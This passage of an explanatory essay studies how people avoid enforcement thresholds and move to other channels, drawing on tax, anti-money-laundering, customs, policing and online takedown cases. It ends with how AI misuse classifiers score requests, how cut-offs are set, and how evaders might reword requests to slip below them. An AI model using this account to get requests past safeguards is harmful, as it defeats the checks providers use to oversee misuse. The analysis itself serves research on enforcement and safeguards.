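A firm can stay below €6 million in revenue by selling less or by hiding sales. If bunching firms had only sold less, the shares of revenue that firms reported spending on materials and on wages should both have jumped as revenue crossed the threshold. The wage share did rise, from about 10% to 11%, but the materials share fell from almost 80% to 78%. This fits firms below the threshold overstating their purchases and understating their wages to save tax. Reported taxable profit was also about 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it, and the gap persisted well away from the threshold. These comparisons are difficult to explain without false reporting, though they do not prove what any one firm did.

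Firms made more effort to avoid auditors than to get a lower tax rate. During the same years, Spain set the corporate tax rate five percentage points lower for small firms, defined by a revenue limit. That limit moved several times, and no bunching appeared below it.

Bunching was also strongest in sectors where auditors had the most records to check. In sectors such as metal manufacturing and transport, which sell mainly to other businesses, the average cut in reported revenue was about €110,000 to €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels it was €60,000 to €70,000. An auditor can compare a manufacturer's declared sales with its customers' declared purchases, but diners rarely keep receipts that could be used to check a restaurant's sales. The published version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), reports the same difference between sectors.

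Firms spend money to stay below a threshold because they fear what happens above it, so heavy bunching suggests that the checks above the threshold work. If no firms bunch below a threshold, they may not mind crossing it. Bunching is therefore not clear evidence that a rule has failed, although it is usually read that way.

Like the cash-reporting threshold, the Spanish threshold became stricter over time because it stayed at €6 million while prices and the economy grew. The number of firms in the unit rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, without a matching increase in staff.

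### Secret thresholds at a Danish bank

Banks set their own alert thresholds and keep them secret. Jensen and colleagues tested whether customers of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, bunched below two of them. Jensen worked at the bank. The paper does not disclose the thresholds or the kinds of transaction they apply to, which it calls type A and type B, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The data cover about 50,000 type A and 250,000 type B transactions, mostly from 2019.

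The method differs slightly from Nershi's. The bins have equal width on a logarithmic scale, because the bank's transactions range from very small to very large. The estimate also counts missing transactions above the threshold as evidence, since a launderer who splits one large payment removes it from there. If *nᵢ* is the share of all transactions in bin *i* and *n̂ᵢ* the predicted share, the estimate is

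*ζ* = Σ(below) (*nᵢ* − *n̂ᵢ*) + Σ(above) (*n̂ᵢ* − *nᵢ*).

A value clearly above zero suggests smurfing. To judge this, Jensen and colleagues redrew the sample at random 10,000 times and set a lower limit at the value that 95% of the results exceeded.

Every lower limit for the real thresholds was below zero, so there was no evidence of smurfing. One version of the test on type B came closest, with an estimate of 0.12% and a lower limit of −0.01%. Two other versions gave negative estimates.

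A null result means little if the test could not have detected avoidance, so Jensen and colleagues simulated data resembling the bank's and replaced some large transactions with smaller ones just under the threshold. Every version of the test detected this when it affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, two of the three versions detected it in type B data, but none did in type A data. The null result is therefore good evidence against widespread smurfing of type B transactions.

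The evidence for type A is weaker than the simulations suggest, because the real data did not follow the fitted curve as closely as the simulated data did. One version of the test gave an estimate of −3.2% on the real data, compared with −0.5% on simulated data without smurfing. Smurfing 0.5% of transactions raised the simulated estimate by about 1.5 percentage points, so the real data could have contained that much smurfing and still produced an estimate well below zero.

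The bank stopped using the type A threshold in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second test. If customers had been staying below the threshold, the distribution of transactions should have changed afterward. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month under the threshold with the same month a year later and found no significant difference. They also found none using two months of data. Longer periods did show a difference, which they attributed to Covid-19 lockdowns.

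This test adds little reassurance. With roughly 4,000 type A transactions a month, it can reliably detect only shifts of about three percentage points or more, and smurfing 0.5% of transactions would cause a shift of less than one point. The test also works only if launderers who knew the threshold learned that it had been retired. Otherwise they would have carried on as before, and the two distributions would have looked alike.

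Even a perfect test for bunching would not rule out evasion. A launderer who does not know the threshold can still split his money into very small amounts to be safe. With the settings in the simulations, the test looks for extra transactions between about half the threshold and the threshold, so it would miss someone who stays below half. Other launderers may have used a different bank or a different kind of transaction. The null result can still show that few customers behaved as if they knew the exact threshold.

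This does not prove that secrecy explains the difference between Spar Nord and the exchanges. The bank's customers may include fewer people with something to hide. Crossing the bank's thresholds also makes less difference than crossing the exchanges' threshold did, because Spar Nord does not flag every transaction above its thresholds and uses other rules that can flag transactions below them.

### Screening everyone or keeping the line secret

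Bunching was absent both under universal screening and at the secret thresholds, but for different reasons. Universal screening removes the reward for making a transaction smaller, while a secret threshold keeps the reward but doesn't let evaders know how small the transaction must be. Universal screening also has no threshold that could leak. A bank can afford to check every customer's identity because each customer goes through the check only once. Each alert, however, takes up a bank officer's time, and Jensen and colleagues note that reviewing all transactions would be prohibitively expensive. When checks are this expensive, the bank has to leave some customers or transactions unexamined and decide how to choose them.

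A secret threshold works only as long as insiders keep it secret. Jensen and colleagues cite cases in which bank employees helped criminals launder money, including at Wells Fargo and at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. An employee who reveals the threshold gives a launderer the same advantage as a public rule would. The bank may be worse off than under a public rule, because it does not know the figure has leaked and has less reason to suspect amounts just below it.

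Regular tests for bunching could expose a leak that had spread widely, and an AI provider could run a similar test on its classifier's scores. A leak to one gang would be much harder to find. In the type A simulation that every version of the test missed, smurfs had replaced 49 large transactions with 106 smaller ones. A single gang with a contact inside the bank might need no more transactions than that in a year. Changing the threshold without notice would make an old leak useless, but a contact who still worked at the bank could leak the new threshold too.

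## Moving to another channel, place or service

A test for bunching misses anyone who takes their money to a different kind of business. To measure this displacement, researchers have to look where the activity might have gone. They rarely have data on all of those places, so their estimates depend heavily on which ones they check.

### The 1996 order in New York

By the mid-1990s, drug cash had become hard to deposit in US banks, and launderers in New York were using money transmitters instead. These are mostly small storefronts where a customer hands over cash for someone abroad to collect. At the time, a customer could send up to $3,000 without showing identification.

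Raymond Kelly, the Treasury's head of enforcement, described the problem at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *Use by the Department of the Treasury of the Geographic Targeting Order* (1997). Twelve transmitters were sending $800 million a year to Colombia. Kelly said that each Colombian household in the area would have had to send about $50,000 to account for this, when the median household earned $27,000. His figure is too high, since $800 million divided among the 25,500 households mentioned at the hearing is about $31,000 each, but that is still more than the median household earned.

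The Treasury responded with a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting on certain businesses in one area for a limited time. Congress had created this power in 1988 because launderers were keeping their transactions below the national $10,000 threshold. From 7 August 1996, the 12 transmitters and their 1,600 agents had to report the sender and recipient whenever a customer sent $750 or more in cash to Colombia. Lawful remittances were usually between $200 and $500, so most families could send money as before. In October the Treasury extended the order to 22 transmitters and about 3,500 agents.

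The targeted firms' business with Colombia fell by about 30%, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (1997). In the first six months, customs officers seized more than $50 million in cash at the borders, about four times as much as in earlier years.

Martin O'Boyle, a police witness at the hearing, testified that transfers above $750 at three large transmitters had fallen by 97%, from $67.5 million to $2.1 million. This is weaker evidence of displacement than the 30% figure, because a customer who split $1,500 into three transfers of $500 would drop out of O'Boyle's count while sending the same amount through the same shop. Some customers probably did this, since investigators obtained warrants to search 22 transmitters that they suspected of structuring under the new threshold.

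Kelly believed most of the missing money had left New York, either through transmitters in other East Coast cities or as smuggled cash. O'Boyle also reported more use of money orders, traveller's cheques and bank accounts that took many small deposits. Other traffickers sold their dollars in New York to Colombian importers, who paid them in pesos in Colombia and used the dollars to buy American goods.

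Transfers to Colombia also fell at the New York transmitters that the order did not cover, although one might have expected them to gain business. FinCEN took this as a sign that a few senior cartel brokers controlled much of the money and had pulled it out of all the city's transmitters at once. If so, the order produced both a diffusion of benefits to other transmitters and displacement to other channels. An evaluation that compared only covered and uncovered transmitters would have found the diffusion but missed the displacement.

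Honest customers may have gained when the launderers left. O'Boyle said the fee for sending money to Colombia dropped from 7% to 5% soon after the order took effect.

### Why seizures are a poor measure of displacement

The fourfold rise in seizures looks like proof that the money had moved from transmitters to suitcases. But seizures depend on how hard officers search as well as on how much cash there is to find. If smugglers carry an amount *M* and customs catches a share *q* of it, seizures are

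*S* = *qM*.

The amount of cash seized, *S*, would quadruple if smugglers carried four times as much cash, if officers caught four times the share, or if both doubled. Here the share caught, *q*, almost certainly rose. Robert Litt of the Justice Department told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that the agencies had expected the order to push cash towards airports and borders, and had stepped up enforcement there beforehand. Nobody reported how much the extra searching contributed to the rise in seizures.

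A few large finds can also change a six-month seizure total. Seizures rose by 40% at New York's Kennedy Airport, 240% at Newark and 606% at Miami's seaport and airport, but officers at the Port of Miami had found $6.2 million in a single shipment of household appliances. Investigators traced $17.3 million of the money seized in Miami back to New York, which is the best evidence of displacement among these figures.

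Even if all the extra seizures were displaced money, they would explain only part of the fall. A fall of 30 per cent from $800 million a year is about $120 million over six months. If $50 million was four times the usual amount, the extra seizures came to about $37 million. The remaining $80 million or so may have gone through undetected, sat in storage, or moved through channels such as the peso brokers, which left no cash to seize at the border. Seizure figures capture less of the displaced money when the evader's new route works better.

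The Treasury nonetheless treated the figures as a success. In May 1997 it proposed a $750 reporting threshold for cash remittances from anywhere in the country to anywhere abroad, and in September it issued similar orders for money going to the Dominican Republic from New York and Puerto Rico. FinCEN's announcement, *Treasury Cracks Down on Remittances to Dominican Republic*, said seizures had risen by 400%, which would be a fivefold increase.

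### The southwest border orders of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Treasury used the same power against Mexican drug cartels. Cheque cashers, currency exchanges, money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border had to file a cash report, with the customer's identification, for transactions of more than $200. The threshold for banks stayed at $10,000.

The New York order had applied to named firms and one destination. The border order applied to every such business in the listed ZIP codes, some of which were surrounded by uncovered ZIP codes, and FinCEN published the list a month before the order took effect. The Treasury had originally planned to keep targeting orders confidential. It explained in 1989 that otherwise "criminals merely will move on to another non-targeted branch", according to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (Koh, 2026), a federal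 appeals court opinion.

Former officials expected this to happen again and advised businesses outside the area to watch for bursts of remittances of $200 or less (Passut, 2025, *FinCEN's Latest GTO Will Rechannel Illicit Funds Through New ZIP Codes*).

The only people shown to have moved were ordinary customers. Esperanza Gomez Escobar owns a small shop in San Diego that cashes cheques and sends money. She told the court that in the order's first week she lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained it to. Some planned to go to shops in other ZIP codes, at least one of which was a five-minute drive away. One customer said a shop outside the area had phoned to invite him over.

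The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) summarises similar accounts from Texas business owners. One owner in the border city of Laredo expected customers to go to the bank next door or to one of about 300 exchange houses across the border in Mexico. Another firm, which the court had already exempted from the reporting order, said it was receiving customers from covered competitors across the street. Most of these witnesses had reason to stress their losses because they wanted the court to block the reporting order, but the accounts from the two states agree.

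Some businesses also changed what they offered. Valuta, an exchange in El Paso, went from filing 10 cash reports a month to 1,500, and capped transactions at just under $200 while it worked through the backlog. According to the Laredo owner, local Walmart stores posted signs saying they would handle only transactions under $200. Any bunching below $200 in these shops' records would partly reflect the shops' own efforts to avoid paperwork.

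None of this shows what the cartels did. The Texas plaintiffs argued that cartels could use ZIP codes that weren't covered, other states, bitcoin or smuggled cash. They also doubted that cartels had been sending much money in small remittances, since moving $1 million at the average of $390 would take 2,564 transfers. Moving the same amount in transfers of $199, to stay under the new threshold, would take 5,026. At the hearing in May 2025, the government had no real information on whether the new reports had revealed anything about cartel structuring.

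FinCEN later reviewed more than a million cash reports and 87,000 SARs on money services businesses along the border. Greene and Woodhouse, in *FinCEN Announces Enforcement Initiative for MSBs Along the Southwest Border* (2025), list the results as six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the IRS and 50 letters about compliance. These actions against the businesses do not show whether launderers had moved elsewhere.

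The two orders probably affected honest customers differently because of their thresholds. The Treasury set the threshold above the usual lawful remittance in 1996, but at about half the average remittance to Mexico in 2025, which gave nearly every customer a reason to leave. FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*.

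| Period | Cash transactions covered | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | More than $200, up to $10,000 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | The same, plus two Arizona counties and more of Texas |
| March to September 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Parts of California, Arizona, Texas and New Mexico |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico |

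Later versions covered whole counties, which closed many of the gaps between targeted ZIP codes, but court rulings opened new ones. In April and May 2025, judges blocked the original order for a group of Texas businesses and for all covered businesses in San Diego and Imperial counties in California. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the California injunction two to one. It found that the Treasury had probably needed to consult the public before issuing the order and had probably failed to consider the cost of compliance.

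The current order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs until 1 March 2027. It exempts businesses protected by an injunction and does not cover California or Arizona. Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a statement from lawyers for some of the businesses, called this a partial retreat. On 7 December 2026, the appeals court that covers Texas also upheld a block on the Treasury's policy, according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). As a result, two neighbouring shops in the same Texas ZIP code can have different reporting thresholds, which makes it very easy to move between them.

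### Philippine importers who changed method

The Philippine customs reform allows a better measurement, because Yang had data on both the loophole the government closed and one it left open. The government required private firms to inspect imports before shipment, but at first only those from nine Asian countries and territories. Imports from everywhere else therefore show what would probably have happened without the reform.

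When the government cut the inspection threshold from $5,000 to $2,500 on 2 May 1990, importers made their shipments smaller to stay below it. The share of goods from the nine countries in shipments worth $2,500 to $5,000 fell, and the share in shipments worth $500 to $2,500 jumped. On 1 November the government cut the threshold again, to $500, and the second share fell as sharply as it had risen. Few importers reduced their shipments to less than $500, probably because packing and shipping such small batches costs too much.

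Many turned instead to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials without duty or inspection. People in the Philippines told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. The table shows each method's share of imports by value, before the reform and after the last cut.

| Method | Nine inspected countries | All other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments of $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% → 3.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
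| Shipments under $500 | 0.25% → 0.30% | 0.11% → 0.14% |
| Export processing zones | 4.9% → 9.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% |

Shipments in the targeted range fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, and shipments to the zones rose by 2.7 points. The three methods together rose by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.3. These figures come from the main estimate, which gives more weight to products and countries with more trade before the reform.

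The data are too imprecise to establish complete displacement, although the result is often summarised that way. A 95% confidence interval for the total runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5, so displacement may have been slight, or avoidance may have increased a good deal. Some firms may also have moved into a zone and legally stopped paying duty. But Yang could not observe other ways of avoiding duty, such as smuggling goods past customs, so total displacement could be larger than the estimate.

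Products with higher tariffs moved more, which supports the view that importers were avoiding duty rather than just the delay of an inspection. For paper products, which had a typical volume of trade, a tariff 10 points higher would have moved an additional 1.6% of imports out of the targeted range and 1.6% into the zones.

Yang estimates that the reform cost the government a net $36.8 million over 15 months. The largest loss was $33.3 million in duty on goods that went through the zones. But the reform would have lost money even without displacement, because the extra inspections, at a minimum of $225 each, cost $28.0 million and recovered only $21.9 million in duty.

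### When switching pays

The condition for switching given earlier comes from comparing the most an evader can gain from each method. With a gain of *V*, a variable cost *a* and a fixed cost *F*, the best result is *V*²/4*a* − *F*. Method 2 is therefore better when

*V*²/4*a*₂ − *F*₂ > *V*²/4*a*₁ − *F*₁.

Moving the fixed costs to one side gives

*V*² (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / 4*a*₁*a*₂ > *F*₂ − *F*₁,

and solving for *V* gives

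*V* > 2 √[ *a*₁*a*₂(*F*₂ − *F*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂) ].

The same algebra applies outside customs if *V* is the gain per unit of activity and the evader chooses how many units to carry out.

Suppose the new method has a variable cost of 8 and costs 5 more to set up than the old one. While the old method has a variable cost of 10, switching pays only for evaders who gain more than 2√200, or about 28, per unit. A crackdown that raises the old method's cost to 20 lowers that figure to 2√66.7, or about 16. Three evaders with different gains would respond like this:

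| Gain per unit | Before the crackdown | After the crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.70 units by the old method | 0.35 units by the old method |
| 20 | 1.00 unit by the old method | 1.25 units by the new method |
| 30 | 1.88 units by the new method | 1.88 units by the new method |
| Total | 3.58 units | 3.48 units |

Use of the old method falls by 79%, from 1.70 units to 0.35, but total evasion falls by only 3%. The largest evader had already switched methods, so the crackdown doesn't affect them. An enforcer who monitored only the old method would think the crackdown had worked extremely well.

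Raising the cost of the old method further has a limited effect on who switches. However high that cost goes, the new method isn't worth setting up for anyone who gains less than 2√40, or about 12.6, per unit, and those people will eventually stop. Raising the set-up cost of the new method would do more to hold back the middle evader. If it rose from 5 to 10, switching would be worthwhile only above a gain of about 23 per unit, so that evader would stay with the old method and halve their activity.

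### How often crime moves

The Philippine case is unusual, because Yang notes that most earlier studies had found little or no displacement. Later reviews of crime prevention have mostly agreed with those studies. Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review in *Criminology* covered 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, and found displacement about as often as diffusion. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the fall in crime in the target area.

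Bowers, Johnson, Guerette and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of police operations in small areas in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. It tended to fall in surrounding areas too, though that change was not statistically significant. Braga, Turchan, Papachristos and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from 65 studies in *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime*.

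A study in Jersey City helps explain why. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff, Ready and colleagues, 2006) followed police crackdowns on a drug market and a street prostitution market. The researchers chose the sites to study displacement and collected data on the surrounding blocks, so they were more likely than most evaluators to detect it. They found diffusion instead. In interviews, offenders said that moving meant learning an unfamiliar area, losing regular customers or working on someone else's territory. In the model's terms, their alternatives had high fixed costs, and few offenders stood to gain enough to justify them.

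These reviews are good evidence that crime doesn't always move. They are weaker evidence about evasion by other methods or in distant places, because most of the studies looked for displacement in the streets next to the target area. Such studies would count a burglar's switch to online fraud, for example, as a prevented burglary.

### Calculating how much was displaced

Criminologists often measure displacement between areas with the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed in 2003. It compares a target area *A*, a surrounding buffer area *B* where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area *C* that shows the general trend. With 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for the period after, the quotient is

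WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

The denominator measures how far crime in the target area fell relative to the control area, and the numerator measures the change in the buffer. If the intervention reduced crime in the target area, a positive quotient means diffusion and a negative one means displacement. At −1, displacement has cancelled the whole gain, and below −1 the intervention has made things worse overall.

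Here is an example with invented figures.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 120 |
| Buffer | 100 | 96 |
| Control | 1,000 | 800 |

The ratio of crime in the target area to crime in the control area fell from 0.20 to 0.15, while the buffer's ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The quotient is 0.02 / −0.05 = −0.4, so displacement cancelled 40% of the gain. If crime had followed the general trend, there would have been 160 crimes in the target area and 80 in the buffer. The police prevented 40 crimes in the target area but displaced 16 into the buffer, for a net reduction of 24. The displacement isn't visible in the raw figures because crime fell in all three areas.

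The Philippine estimates give a rough equivalent. The zones gained 2.7 points and the targeted shipments lost 1.7, a ratio of about −1.6. This ratio is very imprecise because both figures are uncertain.

The quotient is accurate only if the buffer is well chosen. For a burglary project, the surrounding streets are a reasonable guess. A website has no physical neighbourhood, so a researcher has to guess which other services its users might choose.

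### Takedowns and bans online

Moving between online services can be much easier than moving to a new street corner. The available studies of online moves also have an advantage over most police evaluations, because researchers can often observe several competing services at once and measure how quickly activity returns.

The market for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, is a well-measured case. Services known as booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas, Clayton and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but broader disruption had a longer effect. Attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for advertising booters. A coordinated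 FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by a third for at least 10 weeks.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas, Collier and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a larger international operation that began in December 2022. More than half of the booters that police seized in the first wave returned under new web addresses, after a median of one day. All of those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days. But the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, for six weeks at most, and the second had little effect.

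The operators could therefore move in a day, but many of their customers took weeks to follow or find another supplier. Counting returning sites would make the operation look like a failure, and counting visits to the seized services would make it look like a lasting success. The number of attacks is a better measure because it includes attacks bought from any booter.

Illegal markets on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location, recover in a similar way. In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed several of them, including Silk Road 2.0, in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that the operation had limited effects and trade recovered within about two months. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti, Rusnac and colleagues, 2020) traced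 bitcoin payments before and after 24 unexpected market closures. Most of the users who moved went to a single surviving market, usually the largest, and their trading soon recovered. The study describes people who kept trading, so it cannot show how many gave up.

Bans from social platforms have had more varied results. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one devoted to abusing fat people and another to abusing Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) found that many of the forums' users stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they joined did not become noticeably more hateful. This is strong evidence against displacement within Reddit, but the study did not follow people who left the site.

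In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver, Zannettou and colleagues followed two other Reddit communities to the websites they set up after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers after the move. In one of them, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the remaining users became more hostile, so although the ban reduced activity, it may have made what remained worse.

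Displacement seems to have been complete when Parler, a lightly moderated social network, went offline in January 2021. Amazon had stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi, West and colleagues, 2023) used browsing records to follow Parler's users to similar sites such as Gab and Rumble. The shutdown raised their chance of visiting one of those sites on a given day by 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones. Their total activity on fringe sites, including Parler, did not fall.

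### What makes displacement more complete

Displacement is more complete when a close substitute already exists. Parler's users could open an account on a similar site in minutes, and many probably knew where to go. The Reddit communities had to build new websites and persuade members to follow, and they lost people in the move. Someone blocked from one AI model who can switch to a competitor's is more like Parler's users than the Reddit communities.

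The size of the gain also matters, as the Philippine tariffs showed. People with little to gain are more likely to give up when a method becomes harder, so the evaders who remain after a crackdown will on average be more determined. The number of evaders can therefore fall much more than the harm they cause.

Organisation helps evaders move together, whereas a street dealer who moves alone has to leave his customers behind. Cartel brokers could withdraw their funds from New York's money transmitters almost overnight. Dark-web traders converged on the largest surviving market, though no one gave orders.

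Enforcers affect the outcome by choosing how much to cover. An order that stops at the edge of a ZIP code leaves an identical service uncovered five minutes away. In the booter market, closing one site had little effect, but closing many at once, or closing the forum where customers found the sites, reduced attacks for months. Wide coverage also burdens many more honest customers, as the border orders showed.

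Enforcers can also prepare for displacement by watching where evaders are likely to go. In 1996 customs officers were waiting for the cash that the New York order pushed towards the airports. Dutch police went further in 2017 by secretly taking control of Hansa, a dark-web market, about two weeks before other agencies shut down its larger competitor, AlphaBay. Many of AlphaBay's users then signed up to Hansa while the police were running it.

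## What is fixed in AI usage policies and misuse classifiers

AI providers publish their usage policies, and Anthropic also describes what some of its classifiers look for. The training data and cut-offs stay secret, although users learn something about them whenever the system blocks a request.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of developers' practices, lists monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that operate once a model is in use. A provider can change either without building a new model, so neither has to stay fixed for long.

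### The written rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban fraud, malicious hacking, terrorism and child sexual abuse material. They differ on less serious uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban political campaigning and real-money gambling. Anthropic bans deceptive political content but not campaigning as such. It also bans erotic chats, which OpenAI's list does not mention. A user whom one provider turns away can therefore sometimes go to another without breaking the second provider's rules.

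The written rules change slowly. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic also revised its rules in September 2025. OpenAI has revised its rules five times since the start of 2023. Google has not changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) since December of that year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
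| Ban on evasion | Jailbreaking (prompting a model to bypass its safeguards), using several accounts to avoid detection, returning after a ban | Circumventing safeguards, unsolicited safety testing | Circumventing abuse protections or safety filters |
| Exceptions | Verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, contracts with some governments | Case by case, for one partner and one use | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or a large public benefit |

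Like the offence of structuring, the bans on evasion make trying to avoid detection a violation in itself, but the penalties are much lighter. Anthropic may warn users, slow down their access or close their accounts. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account. For someone with years of email there, that is a bigger loss than access to a chatbot. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure counts accounts, not people, so it includes anyone who returned and was caught again more than once.

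Most of the rules depend on the user's purpose, which a classifier cannot observe. Anthropic allows people to test a system's security with the owner's permission and bans the same work without it, yet the two requests could be worded identically. Anthropic acknowledges this and tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". An evader who reads the policy therefore learns only roughly what the classifier will stop.

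### Who may use the models

Providers also restrict who may use their models and from where. Anthropic limits access to listed countries and regions, and its usage policy forbids helping anyone get around that limit. Anthropic also bans unauthorised resale, and OpenAI requires approval for services that give outsiders direct access to its models. Without such rules, a banned user could buy access from a middleman. Providers also have rules about age, such as OpenAI's ban on sexual or violent roleplay involving minors.

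These conditions are public, but they work only if the provider can check whether users meet them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

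Verified-access programmes loosen safeguards for people the provider has checked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let other professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why biologists might need adjusted safeguards. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it is meant to protect against.

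Such programmes resemble the exemptions that some investigators wanted for well-established restaurants, and they have the same weakness. An evader who can't get past the classifier has a reason to borrow, buy or steal a verified account. But a verified user has given the provider a name and has more to lose from a ban.

### What Anthropic discloses about its classifiers

After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

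| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, though some false positives occur |

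Security professionals can use the list to see which work they can plan to do with the model. An evader can also use it to learn which subjects attract attention, but not how a particular request will score. A customer of Spar Nord, the Danish bank with secret alert thresholds, was in a similar position if he knew that the bank monitored large transactions but not what counted as large.

### From training examples to a block

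A classifier starts as a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that describe what the classifier should block and what it should allow. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in 2026, it rewrote these rules, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the new rules and retrained the classifier. The examples train it to score misuse high and legitimate requests low.

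*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how a more recent system calculates the score. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes as it writes. If **x** is the list of those numbers, the probe's raw score is

*z* = **w** · **x** + *b*,

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The system averages this score as the answer grows, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger a block. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

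*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives 3. The combined score is 1.9, which converts to 0.87, so a system with a cut-off of 0.8 would block the answer. If the classifier had given 0, the final score would have been 0.63 and the system would have allowed the answer.

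For most of their tests, the researchers set each classifier's cut-off so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With 10,000 conversations, the cut-off would be just below the tenth-highest score. It therefore reflects how many interruptions a provider will tolerate rather than a particular level of danger. An outsider can know the 0.1% target without knowing which requests score above the cut-off.

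When a score is above the cut-off, the system may refuse to answer, or pass the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute or to a human reviewer. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

### How moving the cut-off changes the errors

In this invented example, a classifier scores 10,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. The last two columns give the errors if the provider sets the cut-off at the bottom of each band.

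| Score | Legitimate requests | Misuse | Misuse missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 8 | 7 | 200 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 700 | 5 | 2 | 900 |
| 0.0–0.2 | 9,000 | 2 | 0 | 9,900 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6 catches 25 more cases of misuse and adds 40 false positives, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 catches only five more cases and adds 700 false positives.

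The table assumes that evaders do not react. If 30 of the 60 evaders in the top band reworded their requests and lowered their scores to 0.7, a cut-off of 0.8 would miss 70 cases instead of 40. A provider that measured its classifier before the change would overestimate how much it was catching.

Fable 5 shows the same trade-off. Anthropic deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. The margin was much larger than for any earlier model, and at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower.

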